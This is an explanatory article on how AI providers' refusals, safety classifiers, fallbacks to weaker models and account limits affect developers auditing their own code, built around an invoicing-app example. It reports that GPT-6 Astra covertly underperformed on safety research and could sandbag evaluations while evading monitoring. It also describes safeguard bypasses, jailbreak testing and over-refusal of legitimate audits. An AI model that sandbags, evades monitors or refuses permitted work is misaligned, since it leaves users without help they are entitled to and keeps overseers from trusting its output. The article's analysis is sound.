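# How AI models limit help with security audits of a developer's own code

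## What a security self-audit involves and what is being limited

In a security self-audit, developers look for security flaws in code or systems they own or maintain so that they can fix them. AI models now do a good part of this work. Providers such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which run the strongest generally available models, also limit what those models will do in cybersecurity, because attackers could use the same skill equally well to find flaws. Developers who ask for an audit of their own application may therefore be refused, lose the session halfway, or get answers from a weaker model than the one they chose. These are all forms of throttling, which means deliberately reducing, for safety reasons, the capability a user gets on a task.

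Herman Õunapuu, a senior product engineer, described one case in a November blog post, techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026). Õunapuu had asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whether a work project had any easy security improvements left to make. Claude Code found an oversight with a one-line fix, and Õunapuu went along with the suggestion. Anthropic's safeguards then stopped the work, after Claude had pointed out the flaw but before it could help prove and repair it. Õunapuu turned to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run outside the original provider's control. With one of these, such as GLM 5.3, Õunapuu proved that the flaw was real, fixed it and verified the fix. This is a single angry account, with no transcript and no mention of which Claude model was running, so it can't be used to judge how common such stops are.

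### The six steps of an audit

Suppose a small web application for invoicing displays an invoice when a user's browser requests its number. The developer wrote code to check that the user is logged in, but not that the user owns the invoice. Any customer can then read someone else's bill by changing the number in the address bar. A security flaw is a mistake like this in the design or code that lets people do something the owner never meant to allow.

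Security specialists call this flaw an insecure direct object reference. In *Preventing Web Application Access Control Abuse* (2023), published by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, American and Australian security agencies warned that such flaws are common and that attackers can use automated tools to find and exploit them at scale. Their examples include a 2019 breach that exposed more than 800 million personal financial files. The broader category, broken access control, still ranks first in the 2025 edition of the OWASP Top 10, a standard ranking of web application risks, and was found in 3.73% of the applications tested, according to CPO Magazine's *OWASP Top 10 2025*. The agencies also said these flaws are hard to prevent outside the development process, because each application has its own rules about who may see what, and no off-the-shelf library can supply those rules. The developer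 is therefore the natural person to look for these flaws.

The audit begins with a list of entry points, the places where the application accepts input from outside, such as the login form, the list of invoices, the page for a single invoice and the PDF download. Peter Stöckli, a security researcher at GitHub, told Zorz in *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits* (2026) that his team's AI agents draw up such a list before looking for flaws, and for most items also record what the developers intended. The intention matters because an invoicing application is supposed to show invoices, and doing so is a flaw only when the viewer shouldn't have access to them.

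The second step is to read the code behind each entry point and look for missing checks. For example, the code for editing and deleting an invoice might check that the logged-in user owns it, while the code for viewing it does not. Stöckli considers language models especially good at spotting such inconsistencies, so his team started with login and permission flaws.

Reading the code can only raise a suspicion, because an earlier layer of the application might already filter out requests for other people's invoices, in which case the code is untidy but safe. So in step three the developer runs a copy of the application on their own machine, creates two test users, logs in as one and requests an invoice belonging to the other. If the invoice comes back, the flaw is real. OWASP's *Testing for Insecure Direct Object References (OTG-AUTHZ-004)*, part of a long-standing public guide for testers,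 describes the same check with the same example of an invoice number. An exploit is code or a procedure that makes use of a flaw. A proof of concept is a minimal exploit that shows the flaw is real, such as the developer's single request for a test invoice.

Step four is the patch, which is probably one line that compares the user with the owner. A check that admits only the owner would be too strict, because it would shut out an accountant the owner has invited to see the books. One team quoted in Anthropic's May 2026 guide, *Using LLMs to secure source code*, named over-restrictive patches as its most common failure. The developer therefore repeats the request from step three, which should now fail, and confirms that legitimate users still get through.

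Step five turns that request into a permanent automated test, which fails and alerts the developer if someone later rewrites the invoice page and drops the check. Anthropic recommends writing the test before the patch, to see it fail on the old code. Step six is to search for the same mistake elsewhere, because developers who forget a check in one place have often forgotten it in another. The PDF download might lack the same check, or the page for credit notes might have a related omission.

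### Where the audit resembles an attack

Step three is the awkward one for a provider because the developer's test changes an identifier in a web address, which CISA and its partners list among the ways attackers abuse these flaws. An attacker's request to a live server can match the developer's character for character, apart from the address of the machine. The difference lies in whose server it is, whose invoices are on it and who agreed to the test, and the request contains none of this. Running everything on a local copy only partly helps, because a thief who has stolen the source code can also run a local copy and rehearse an attack there.

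Security work is dual use, meaning that the same knowledge or technique serves both defence and attack. This ambiguity is present from the first message. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a request to scan a private Python codebase for common flaws, which may be routine defensive testing or the first step of a breach. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) makes the same point about the phrase "find vulnerabilities in my code" and concedes that restrictions built around this ambiguity have historically created friction for good-faith work. Still, step two gives the user only a description of a weakness, while step three gives them a working way to exploit it.

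Letting the model find and patch flaws but not demonstrate them would weaken the later steps of the audit. Without the test request, the developer does not know whether there is anything to patch, and afterwards has no direct evidence that the patch worked. The automated test in step five repeats the same request but expects the opposite result. Security teams working with Anthropic reported that adding a second AI agent to disprove each finding roughly halved the share of reported flaws that nobody could exploit, and that requiring this agent to build a proof of concept brought the rate of false alarms close to zero. One tester's AI-written patches were of uneven quality until the model had to re-run the proof of concept against the patched code. These practitioners' reports were relayed by a company that sells the model and give no counts, but it is easy to believe that demonstrating flaws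 would have these effects.

The dependence is not absolute, since Anthropic also notes that several teams, including its own, have done well by having models read source code without running anything, though they then spent more time on checking. How much a developer loses at step three depends on the flaw. Anyone who can build an invoicing application can send the test request by hand in a minute or two. But proving that a memory error in a program that reads image files is exploitable can take a specialist days, so the model's help with the proof may be most of what the developer wanted.

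By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 vulnerabilities found by scanning open-source software, and knew of 97 that had been patched. That ratio does not apply to developers fixing their own code, because the scanned projects belong to other people and have overworked maintainers. But Anthropic concluded more generally that the bottleneck has moved from finding flaws to verifying, triaging and patching them. A limit that allows discovery but interrupts these later steps would restrict help where developers most need it.

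### How a self-audit differs from other security work

Several other kinds of security work use the same techniques under different permissions. In a penetration test, a client asks assessors to attack its systems. NIST's *Penetration Testing*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, collects definitions in which assessors try to get round a system's security features, typically "under specific constraints". The client gives permission, and the tester needs to be able to show it. CISA and its partners recommend regular penetration tests and suggest taking legal advice on which systems to include, but acknowledge that some organisations lack the skill or the money for them. A two-person firm with an invoicing product is likely to be one of these, and an AI-assisted self-audit may be the only serious examination its code ever gets.

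A bug bounty is a software owner's standing invitation to outsiders to look for flaws and report them privately, perhaps for a reward. KIOS's *How AI is getting better at finding security holes* (2026) describes how Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the data-transfer tool cURL, relies on outside researchers who report flaws privately. Bounty hunters have the owner's permission within published rules, but they usually cannot change the code.

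Researchers may examine other people's software without being invited. GitHub's team examines projects that others maintain, checks every finding by hand and includes a proof of concept in each report so that maintainers do not have to rely on a description. Stöckli told Zorz that this contributes to a fix rate of 95%. An attacker would prepare in the same way but would not report the findings to the maintainer.

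In a self-audit, the same person owns the code, authorizes the test, runs it and applies the fix. The audit doesn't require a third party's consent and need not touch a third party's data, which is why developers find a refusal here much harder to accept than a refusal to probe a stranger's website. Some cases are less clear. Most applications consist largely of libraries that other people wrote, so an audit of a developer's own product soon becomes partly research on other people's software. techtipsy mentions another mixed case. When an exploit for a popular component becomes public, Õunapuu wants to know whether an attacker could adapt it to work against Õunapuu's own services. The system under test belongs to the person asking, but the exploit came from elsewhere and would work on many other systems too.

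A model can only infer these distinctions from the code, the wording of the request and whatever the user says about ownership.

### Why the limits arrived in 2026

Providers had restricted plainly malicious requests for years. Restrictions began to affect ordinary audits when models became so good at finding and exploiting flaws that providers began treating the models themselves as high-risk. Stenberg dated the noticeable improvement to early 2026, after a round of new releases in late 2025.

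On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, an internal system for classifying dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) defines a High model as one that removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations.

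OpenAI did not establish that the model could do either. It concluded that it could no longer rule the capability out, because GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the thresholds OpenAI had set on three tests. On professional-level hacking puzzles, the model matched its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. On CVE-Bench, where a model must find and exploit known types of flaws in web applications without seeing their source code, it scored 90% against its predecessor's 87%. It improved most on the Cyber Range, a set of simulated networks in which the model has to plan and complete an entire intrusion. It solved 80% of the scenarios at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 53% for its predecessor. OpenAI acknowledged that the simulated networks lacked the active defenders a hardened target would have, and it considered passing all three tests necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. Irregular,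 an outside security lab, ran a separate test of multi-stage attacks, and the model solved none of it.

The decision was a precaution against sustained campaigns of espionage, disruption or large-scale theft, which are far more serious than anything at stake in the invoicing application. OpenAI gave less weight to CVE-Bench as a measure of overall risk because flaws in web applications have less widespread effects than flaws in operating systems. But because the safeguards apply to a general-purpose coding model, they affect everyone who uses it to look for flaws. OpenAI delayed full access for developers who wanted to build the model into their own software, as Goldman reported in *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* (2026). It also began sending traffic that its monitors flagged as high-risk to the less capable GPT-5.2, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*.

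In April 2026, Anthropic offered its Mythos Preview model to only about 50 selected organisations, citing the risk of misuse. According to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Mythos turned a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 usable attacks, compared with two for Anthropic's previous flagship. The article also criticises Anthropic for publishing mostly its successes and not disclosing how often Mythos flagged sound code as vulnerable, which made the decision hard for outsiders to judge. Anthropic places narrower limits on the models it sells to everyone. For example, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 can hand a conversation over to the older Opus 4.8, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains.

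## Refusals, blocks, switches to weaker models and account limits

Opus 5's handover to Opus 4.8 is a fallback, one of four forms of throttling that a self-audit can run into. In a trained refusal, the model the developer chose declines the request because of how the provider trained it. In a block, a safety classifier stops the request or cuts off the answer, and no model replies. The classifier is a separate, smaller AI system that reads requests and outputs and flags those that look dangerous. In a fallback, a classifier also flags the request, but a less capable model then answers it. With an account limit, the provider reacts to a pattern of earlier activity by restricting what the user or organisation can do afterwards, sometimes even with requests unrelated to security.

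The terms "refusal" and "block" overlap in practice. Anthropic's API, the interface through which a developer's own software calls its models, reports a classifier's block as a "refusal", although the model may never have received the request. OpenAI separates the two in the troubleshooting guide for Daybreak, its verified-access programme for security work. The guide describes system-level messages, which block, slow or reroute a request, and model-level refusals, in which the model responds but declines to help. The difference matters somewhat in practice because a model that declines can give its reasons and may still do part of the job. A classifier's block gives the developer only a category and a stock sentence, such as this sample from Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*: "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm."

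### One request on its way through the system

Suppose the developer of the invoicing application has reached step three of the audit and asks a coding agent to start a local copy, log in as one test user and request another user's invoice. The agent sends the model that instruction along with the earlier conversation, the source files it has opened and the output of the commands it has run.

A provider can restrict a developer's account before it examines a request's content. If it has suspended the developer's access to the model, every request fails. If it is monitoring the account more closely, even requests unrelated to security may have to wait for an extra check.

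When classifiers flagged a prompt meant for Anthropic's Fable 5, the model never received it, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from deeplearning.ai. Anthropic says the checks on Opus 5 and 5.5 cover everything the model reads, including memory, files, web search results and content from connected services. A developer can therefore trigger a fallback without typing anything suspicious. For example, the agent might open an old test file full of attack strings or fetch a public warning about a library the application uses.

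A classifier can also stop an answer after it has begun. Since the Claude 4 models, Anthropic has run classifiers on answers while the model streams them (sends them piece by piece), according to its *Handle streaming refusals*. If a classifier stops the answer, the developer sees a proof or patch that breaks off partway, which Anthropic advises treating as incomplete and discarding. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added activation classifiers, which examine the model's internal numerical state as it works, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

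If the request gets through all this, the model may still refuse it. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the standard release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refuses to create proof-of-concept exploits. The developer's single request for a test invoice is technically a request for such an exploit, but it is unclear whether Astra would treat it as one.

An agent goes through these checks many times in one audit because it sends the result of each command back to the model as a new request. If classifiers wrongly flagged one harmless request in 200, and flags were independent, an audit of 200 requests would have a 63% chance of at least one interruption. Real flags are correlated because the same files and messages stay in the conversation and the classifiers read them again with each request. Some audits therefore probably have several interruptions while others have none.

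### How Claude switches models

In Anthropic's own applications, including Claude Code, a cybersecurity request flagged on Opus 5 or 5.5 goes to Opus 4.8 by default. The application reruns the request in the same conversation, shows a notice and labels the answer with the model's name. The conversation then stays on Opus 4.8. The developer can switch back to the stronger model, but the flagged request remains in the conversation and can trigger the classifiers again. An audit flagged at step three is therefore likely to finish on the weaker model, even though the patch and permanent test that follow might not have been flagged on their own.

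Anthropic notes that developers can turn off automatic switching to a weaker model. If a request is flagged, the conversation then pauses, and the developer decides whether to revise the request or send it to the weaker model.

The Fable models, Anthropic's most capable generally available line, switch to different substitute models depending on the topic. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists Opus 4.8 as the substitute for offensive cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology, on both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Anthropic warns that users of these two models should expect high fallback rates even on routine security tasks. Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, has the same two substitutes, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*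 (2026).

A developer on the newest Fable who asks for a penetration test of their own application thus gets an older model than a biologist whose question is flagged. This is probably because Opus 5 has its own cyber classifiers, which would often flag the same request. Opus 4.8 also has safeguards, and if they block the request too, the developer gets no answer from either model. Anthropic's cheaper current models, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, also have classifiers.

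The substitute also works with less information than the model it replaces. Claude models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic stores it in blocks that only certain models can read. When a conversation on Fable 5.1 falls back to Opus 4.8, Anthropic's API drops those blocks. If the switch comes partway through a streamed answer, Opus 4.8 receives the text written so far, but not the reasoning or tool calls. In the invoicing audit, Opus 4.8 would normally still have the source files from earlier in the conversation, but it would not have the stronger model's reasoning about why the invoice page might be vulnerable, unless the visible answer had included it.

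In larger audits, a lead agent often hands out files or questions to sub-agents. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that in Claude Code only the sub-agent that hits a refusal moves to Opus, while the rest of the session continues on Fable 5. An audit can therefore end up with one agent on a weaker model, probably the one that was trying to prove that flaws were real, since the others were only reading code.

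### Software that calls Claude directly

Some developers build their own audit tools, such as a script that reviews the day's code changes every night. These tools call the API, which does not switch models unless the developer has configured a fallback. Without one, a flagged call returns an empty answer with the stop reason "refusal" and, usually, the category "cyber". It also returns the status code 200, which means success, so Anthropic warns that a monitoring system that only counts errors will miss the refusal. In a batch job, where a developer submits many requests at once, a refused request has the result type "succeeded".

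This makes it easy to get a false all-clear. A script that counts the flaws listed in each answer would count zero in an empty one and might report that the day's code was clean. To avoid this, the developer has to make the script check the stop reason for every answer. In Anthropic's Managed Agents product, a refused turn ends and the session goes idle, so an overnight audit would still be unfinished in the morning.

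Bricken and colleagues point out that Anthropic offers no account-wide setting for falling back to another model, so developers must request it on each API call. Calls made by sub-agents need the setting too. When it is on, the response names the model that answered, a marker shows where one model took over from another, and a usage record lists every attempt.

For about an hour after a fallback, the API sends further requests in the same conversation to the substitute without first trying the chosen model. These answers carry no marker because no refusal occurred in that turn, so software has to check the usage record or the model's name to learn which model replied. Anthropic describes this routing as best-effort and tells developers that the API may try the chosen model again at any time. A long audit could therefore switch back and forth between the two models.

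These signals were weaker when Fable 5 was new. Bricken and colleagues described how, in June 2026, if a classifier flagged a streamed request before any output, the stream began with the substitute model's answer and no event marked the switch. Developers had to check the usage record at the end of the stream. The API now puts a marker at the start of such a stream. Testing tools have also adapted. For example, Inspect, a framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports a refusal under its own stop reason, "content_filter", and passes on the category.

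Anthropic doesn't charge for a cybersecurity request that it blocks before any output, although the attempt counts towards the customer's rate limit. If it blocks the request partway through an answer, the customer pays for the input and the text already streamed. An answer from a fallback model costs extra, at that model's price.

Switching could also be expensive because each model needs its own prompt cache, a stored copy of the processed conversation that avoids reprocessing it at each turn. In June, Bricken and colleagues reported that writing a cache costs 1.25 or 2 times the normal input price, depending on how long the cache lasts, and that reading one costs a tenth of the normal input price. Switching in the middle of a long audit would therefore make the conversation so far at least 12.5 times as expensive to process on that turn. Anthropic gives customers a credit to cover the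 difference, except after a refusal from Haiku 5.5 or in a batch job.

Anthropic charges for requests that it blocks before any output if they fall under biology, frontier AI development or attempts to extract the model's reasoning. It says these categories had the lowest rates of false positives (legitimate requests flagged by a classifier) as of September 2026. Cybersecurity is not among them, which implies that the cyber classifiers stop legitimate work more often.

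### Rerouting, errors and suspensions at OpenAI

OpenAI started by sending flagged GPT-5.3-Codex traffic to the weaker GPT-5.2 in early 2026. Its checks at first applied to whole accounts rather than individual requests, and affected developers could regain the stronger model by verifying their identity. The API's request logs showed which model had responded, but among the clients for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, only the alpha version of the command-line program initially displayed a notice. OpenAI promised notices in the other clients within days and planned to check individual requests in most cases later.

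OpenAI now relies on errors and suspensions for software that calls its API. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes monitors that watch for suspicious cyber activity on models the company rates High or Critical. If the activity passes certain thresholds, OpenAI temporarily revokes access to those models, and further calls return an error with the code "cyber_policy". OpenAI also blocks single requests from organisations whose data it does not retain, presumably because it has no stored traffic to review later. The resulting error can arrive in the middle of a streamed answer.

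If a company attaches a separate identifier to each of its end users, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, the whole organisation may lose access. Suppose the firm behind the invoicing application also uses the model to draft payment reminders, without identifiers. One developer's audit could then take the reminders offline as well. The suspension lasts seven days unless OpenAI's support team lifts it sooner.

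With GPT-5.6, OpenAI introduced a delay in Codex for requests that look risky. The developer sees a message that the request needs additional safety checks, and a further automated check runs. Codex then either continues the answer or replaces it with the message "This content can't be shown". OpenAI may also offer to retry the request on GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but less capable model. OpenAI says that Codex will not silently switch models through this control, so the developer decides whether to switch, whereas Anthropic's applications switch by default.

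If an account has many recent flagged requests, the extra check may temporarily run on every request it sends to GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, the two more capable models, whatever the subject. New flagged activity can extend this period, so a developer who spends a week proving and fixing flaws could keep prolonging the delays. OpenAI concedes in *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* that its system-level safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol can block legitimate defensive work. Rerouting also continues, since the Daybreak troubleshooting guide still lists a message for requests sent to a fallback model.

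GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is the first model the company rates Critical in cybersecurity, the level above High. OpenAI means by this that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and write working exploits for them without step-by-step human direction. The rules on errors and suspensions should therefore apply to Astra on the API, although the two models OpenAI names in them are GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber.

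OpenAI put more effort into trained refusals for Astra. It tested the model with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving help it should refuse. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests don't measure how many honest audits Astra refuses, but OpenAI warned that it expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intends.

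Astra's refusals also depend on who is asking. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the model was trained so that it can refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. This account limit works through a trained refusal and is hard to recognise from outside. Two developers could send the same audit request and get different answers, and OpenAI's two launch documents don't mention notifying the developer who gets the stricter one.

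Another safeguard on Astra monitors the model's own conduct rather than the developer's. It checks the model's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour whenever the model uses tools, including in any audit where an agent runs a local copy of the application. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the developer may be able to review the action and continue. On the API, the task stops. OpenAI says its checks can also interrupt long-running agents and work with no obvious connection to security. To the developer, these interruptions look much like a block.

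### Whether the developer can tell

The harm throttling does to an audit depends largely on whether the developer learns of it, whether the work continues and whether an automated agent can detect the change.

| What happens | Is the developer told? | Does work continue? | Can software detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | Yes, in the reply | Only where the model will still help | On Claude's API, from the stop reason; otherwise perhaps only from the wording |
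| Block on Claude's API | Only if the calling software passes it on | No | Yes, from the stop reason, though the status code signals success |
| Block or suspension on OpenAI's API | Yes, by an error | No | Yes, from the error code |
| Fallback in Claude's applications | Yes, by a notice and a label | Yes, on a weaker model | In Claude Code, from a separate log entry |
| Fallback on Claude's API | Only if the calling software passes it on | Yes, on a weaker model | Yes, from the usage record |
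| Codex rerouting in early 2026 | At first in one client only | Yes, on GPT-5.2 | From the API's request logs |
| Extra check on GPT-5.6 in Codex | Yes, by a message | After a delay, or not at all | Unclear |
| Stricter refusals for flagged Astra users | OpenAI mentions no notice | In part | Not from a single reply |

After an open refusal, the developer knows that the audit has not happened and can run the test by hand, try another model or apply for verified access. Switching to a weaker model keeps the work moving, which is better for most tasks because the developer can judge whether the result is good enough. But the hoped-for result of an audit is that no flaws are found, and that is reassuring only if the model would probably have found a flaw if there were one.

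As a hypothetical example, suppose the developer thinks there is a 30% chance that the application lacks an ownership check somewhere. The stronger model would find such a flaw 90% of the time and the weaker model 60% of the time, and neither raises false alarms. If the stronger model finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to about 4% (0.03 divided by 0.73). If the weaker model finds nothing, the chance is still about 15% (0.12 divided by 0.82). A developer who does not know about the switch to the weaker model will believe the chance is 4% when it is 15%, and may release the application as a result. After a refusal, the developer knows that the chance is still 30%.

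By the same arithmetic, an audit by a weaker model that cuts the risk from 30% to 15% is better than no audit, as long as the developer knows about the switch. The switch does harm when the developer isn't told. The two models may also be about equally good at finding a simple missing check, in which case the switch makes little difference. The gap between them probably matters more for flaws that depend on how several parts of an application interact.

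A similar mistake can happen with the proof in step three. If the weaker model tries and fails to demonstrate a suspected flaw, the developer cannot tell whether the suspicion was wrong or the test was badly written, and may dismiss a real flaw.

Nobody sees the notice during an unattended Claude Code run. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Code recorded the switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 in a separate log event, not in the answer itself. Evaluators had to search the logs to find and separate out the tasks that Opus had done. A developer who reads only the lead agent's summary the next morning has even less reason to check the logs.

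### Hidden limits and covert underperformance

Fable 5 launched in June 2026 with hidden limits on requests about AI development. Users protested, and Anthropic made the limits visible within days. The guide that Bricken and colleagues published on 9 June listed classifier categories for cybersecurity, biology and extracting the model's reasoning, but none for AI development. Anthropic now has a separate category for AI development, which it says covers help with building competing models, a use its commercial terms restrict.

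These limits were deliberate, like the fallbacks for security work, but they had a different purpose and users were not told about them. Anthropic now says that all fallbacks on Opus 5 and 5.5 are transparent. The episode is still relevant to audits because it shows that a provider can limit a model without telling developers, and that outsiders may have to complain before the provider changes this.

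During Fable 5.2's training, Anthropic also held back gains in certain skills that could speed up AI research, such as improving the architecture of language models, and put the resulting performance at roughly the level of Opus 5.5, Help Net Security reported. Anthropic says that related abilities such as agentic coding are unaffected. No particular request triggers this kind of limit, so users can't be notified when it takes effect and have to rely on what Anthropic announces at release.

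In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had covertly underperformed on safety research. Nobody had designed this behaviour, so it is not throttling. According to OpenAI, Astra had shown a related ability in launch tests, where it could underperform in evaluations without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. Users would find this harder to notice than any switch to a weaker model, because the model they chose does answer and the response carries no sign that anything is wrong.

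OpenAI's finding concerns safety research, so it is not evidence that Astra holds back when auditing an invoicing application. If Astra did hold back, checking the model's name would not reveal it. A developer can test this more directly by putting a known flaw into a test copy of the application, for example by deleting the ownership check from a page, and seeing whether the audit finds it. If the audit misses the flaw, the developer has good reason to distrust a clean result on the real code, whichever model produced it.

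## Which audit requests are allowed, and why filters block more than the rules forbid

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic published a list that developers can use to check in advance which parts of an audit Fable 5 should allow. It sorts cybersecurity work into four categories by how much it helps attackers compared with defenders. The list describes how Anthropic intends its classifiers to behave, and the company warns that this may change. In practice, the classifiers block much more than the rules forbid. Some of the extra blocking is error, but much of it is deliberate.

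### The four categories

Prohibited use covers work that is far more useful to attackers than to defenders, such as writing or debugging malware, encrypting someone's data for ransom, hiding from antivirus software, smuggling stolen data out of a network and sabotaging power or water systems. Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly use some of these techniques, but blocks them all because they can do so much harm and appear so often in real attacks. A self-audit rarely needs any of them. The most likely exception is denial of service, or overloading a system until it stops working. For example, a developer might reasonably ask whether a flood of PDF downloads could take the invoicing application offline, even though the subject is prohibited.

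High-risk dual use includes much of what security professionals do, such as penetration tests, bug bounties, writing exploits, getting past a login and moving from one compromised machine to the next. It also includes security assessments of payment systems, so an audit of an application that handles bank transfers may come close to this category. Anthropic considers these activities risky because they imitate attacks. Legitimate work differs from an attack in who does it and who authorized it. Anthropic planned to block all these activities on Fable 5 until it had better ways to limit access to people it knew were acting in good faith.

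The low-risk dual-use category leans towards defence. It covers finding flaws that other models or tools can already find, scanning publicly reachable systems and testing encryption protocols for research. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but admits that it still blocks a large fraction.

Benign use is ordinary defensive and IT work, such as secure coding, debugging, installing patches, configuring firewalls, reading logs and fixing simple or known flaws. Anthropic does not intend to block any of this work and regards any blocks as probable false positives.

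Classifiers may interrupt even work that Anthropic labels benign. For example, Anthropic's list treats reverse engineering of malware as benign, but the October 2026 version of its help page *Cyber Verification Program* lists malware analysis among the kinds of work that classifiers may interrupt. The page describes looser limits for users whose identity and work the company has checked.

### Flaws that other models would miss

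Finding a flaw can be low-risk or high-risk dual use, depending on uplift, which is how much a model adds to what a person could already do with other tools. Anthropic thinks it is beneficial for Fable 5 to find and fix flaws that many widely available models can also find. It calls finding flaws that those models cannot find "high-uplift", and it aimed to block this on Fable 5. It was thinking mainly of very complex flaws that usually only top security experts can identify.

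For most flaws, Anthropic accepts the security community's long-held view that reports help defenders, who learn what to fix, more than they help attackers. But attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a public report or even a patch, so Anthropic blocks the automatic writing of exploits. It also worries that attackers could trick Fable 5 into reliably finding types of flaws that no other model can find. Defenders would then have no comparable tool for finding those flaws first.

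The missing ownership check in the invoicing application is almost certainly an ordinary flaw by this standard. But suppose the application also stores finished PDFs for reuse, and sends one customer another's invoice when both download at the same moment just after a credit note is issued. Finding that flaw requires following several parts of the program at once, which perhaps only the strongest model could do. The developer needs help with this flaw more than with the missing check, but it is the one that a ban on high-uplift finding would exclude.

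The distinction is also hard to apply to a request. When a developer asks for a search of the whole codebase, neither the developer nor the provider knows what the search will find. A classifier that examines answers could in principle stop a complex finding as the model writes it, but it would have to estimate what every other available model could have found.

That comparison changes as other models improve. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw disclosed in December 2021 in a widely used logging library. On Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks, a jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell before any other tool could would rate as severe. The same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. By this logic, each release of a strong rival or open-weight model moves some flaws from high-risk to low-risk, though developers cannot tell which.

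### Where the six steps of the invoicing audit fall

Anthropic has since changed its rule on flaw-finding, as described below. The table lists each step of the invoicing audit with its original category and its status under the rules for Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and later models.

| Step | Original category | Position under the later rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List the entry points | Benign if the model reads the code; low-risk dual use if it scans a public site | Clearly allowed when the model works from the code |
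| 2. Look for missing checks | Low-risk dual use, or high-risk if other models would miss the flaw | Allowed in source code |
| 3. Prove the flaw on a local copy | Between checking a finding and writing an exploit | Disputable |
| 4. Write the patch | Benign | Clearly allowed, though retesting repeats step 3 |
| 5. Add a permanent test | Benign, though the test contains the request from step 3 | Allowed on paper |
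| 6. Look for the same mistake elsewhere | As for step 2 | Allowed in source code, restricted in compiled libraries |

The dispute over step three comes from Anthropic's wording. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* lists exploit generation and penetration testing among the requests that can switch a conversation from Opus 5 or 5.5 to Opus 4.8. Changing a number in a web address to fetch another user's invoice is a very small example of both. But Anthropic also allows users to triage security issues with these models, and it is hard to work out which findings are real and urgent without some kind of proof.

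Anthropic's policy permits some demonstrations of flaws in code. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that the security company Gray Swan tested the model's safeguards on 24 code files, each containing a known flaw. The model identified the flaws and in some cases wrote inputs that demonstrated them, but it produced no working exploit. Anthropic did not count the demonstrations as failures because its policy allows them. The *System Card* also lists fixes and the tests that verify them as permitted, which supports step five.

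The distinction between a demonstration and a working exploit makes sense for memory errors. A malformed image that crashes a program shows that the error is real, but an attacker may need days of further work to turn the crash into control of the machine. With the missing ownership check, the request that demonstrates the flaw also delivers the invoice, so the demonstration is already a complete exploit. Broken access control is the top category in the OWASP ranking, so the rule is least clear for a type of flaw that is especially common in web applications.

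Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* also separates checking a flaw from writing an exploit. In a later version of the program, the lowest tier of verified access covers validating vulnerabilities, while developing exploits requires the tier above. Anthropic tells unverified users that they may need to join if its safeguards block their work, and gives validating exploits as an example. So the safeguards may block a developer at step three even when the policy allows the work.

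Anthropic is also inconsistent about ownership. The October help page allows everyone to look for flaws in "your own source code", whereas the system cards refer to source code without mentioning who owns it. Code rarely shows whether the user owns it, so the help page's narrower wording is probably a condition on the user that the classifier can't check.

### How the line moved during 2026

In its 9 June launch announcement for Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.8 would handle any request its classifiers detected as related to cybersecurity (quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*). As worded, this rule was so broad that even the benign steps of an audit could trigger a switch to Opus 4.8.

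Three days later, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The order barred access by foreign nationals. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

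Fable 5 came back with a stricter classifier, which Anthropic said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* described the added limits as a response to the government's concerns. Anthropic tightened the classifier even though it considered the behaviour in the Amazon report routine defensive work and found in tests that weaker models could identify the same flaws.

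The first relaxation came with Opus 5 on 24 July. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, its safeguards matched Fable 5's, except that everyone could now use it to look for flaws in source code. Anthropic still blocked searches for flaws in binaries, the compiled files that a computer runs. Attackers often have only the binary, while the people who maintain a program normally have its source.

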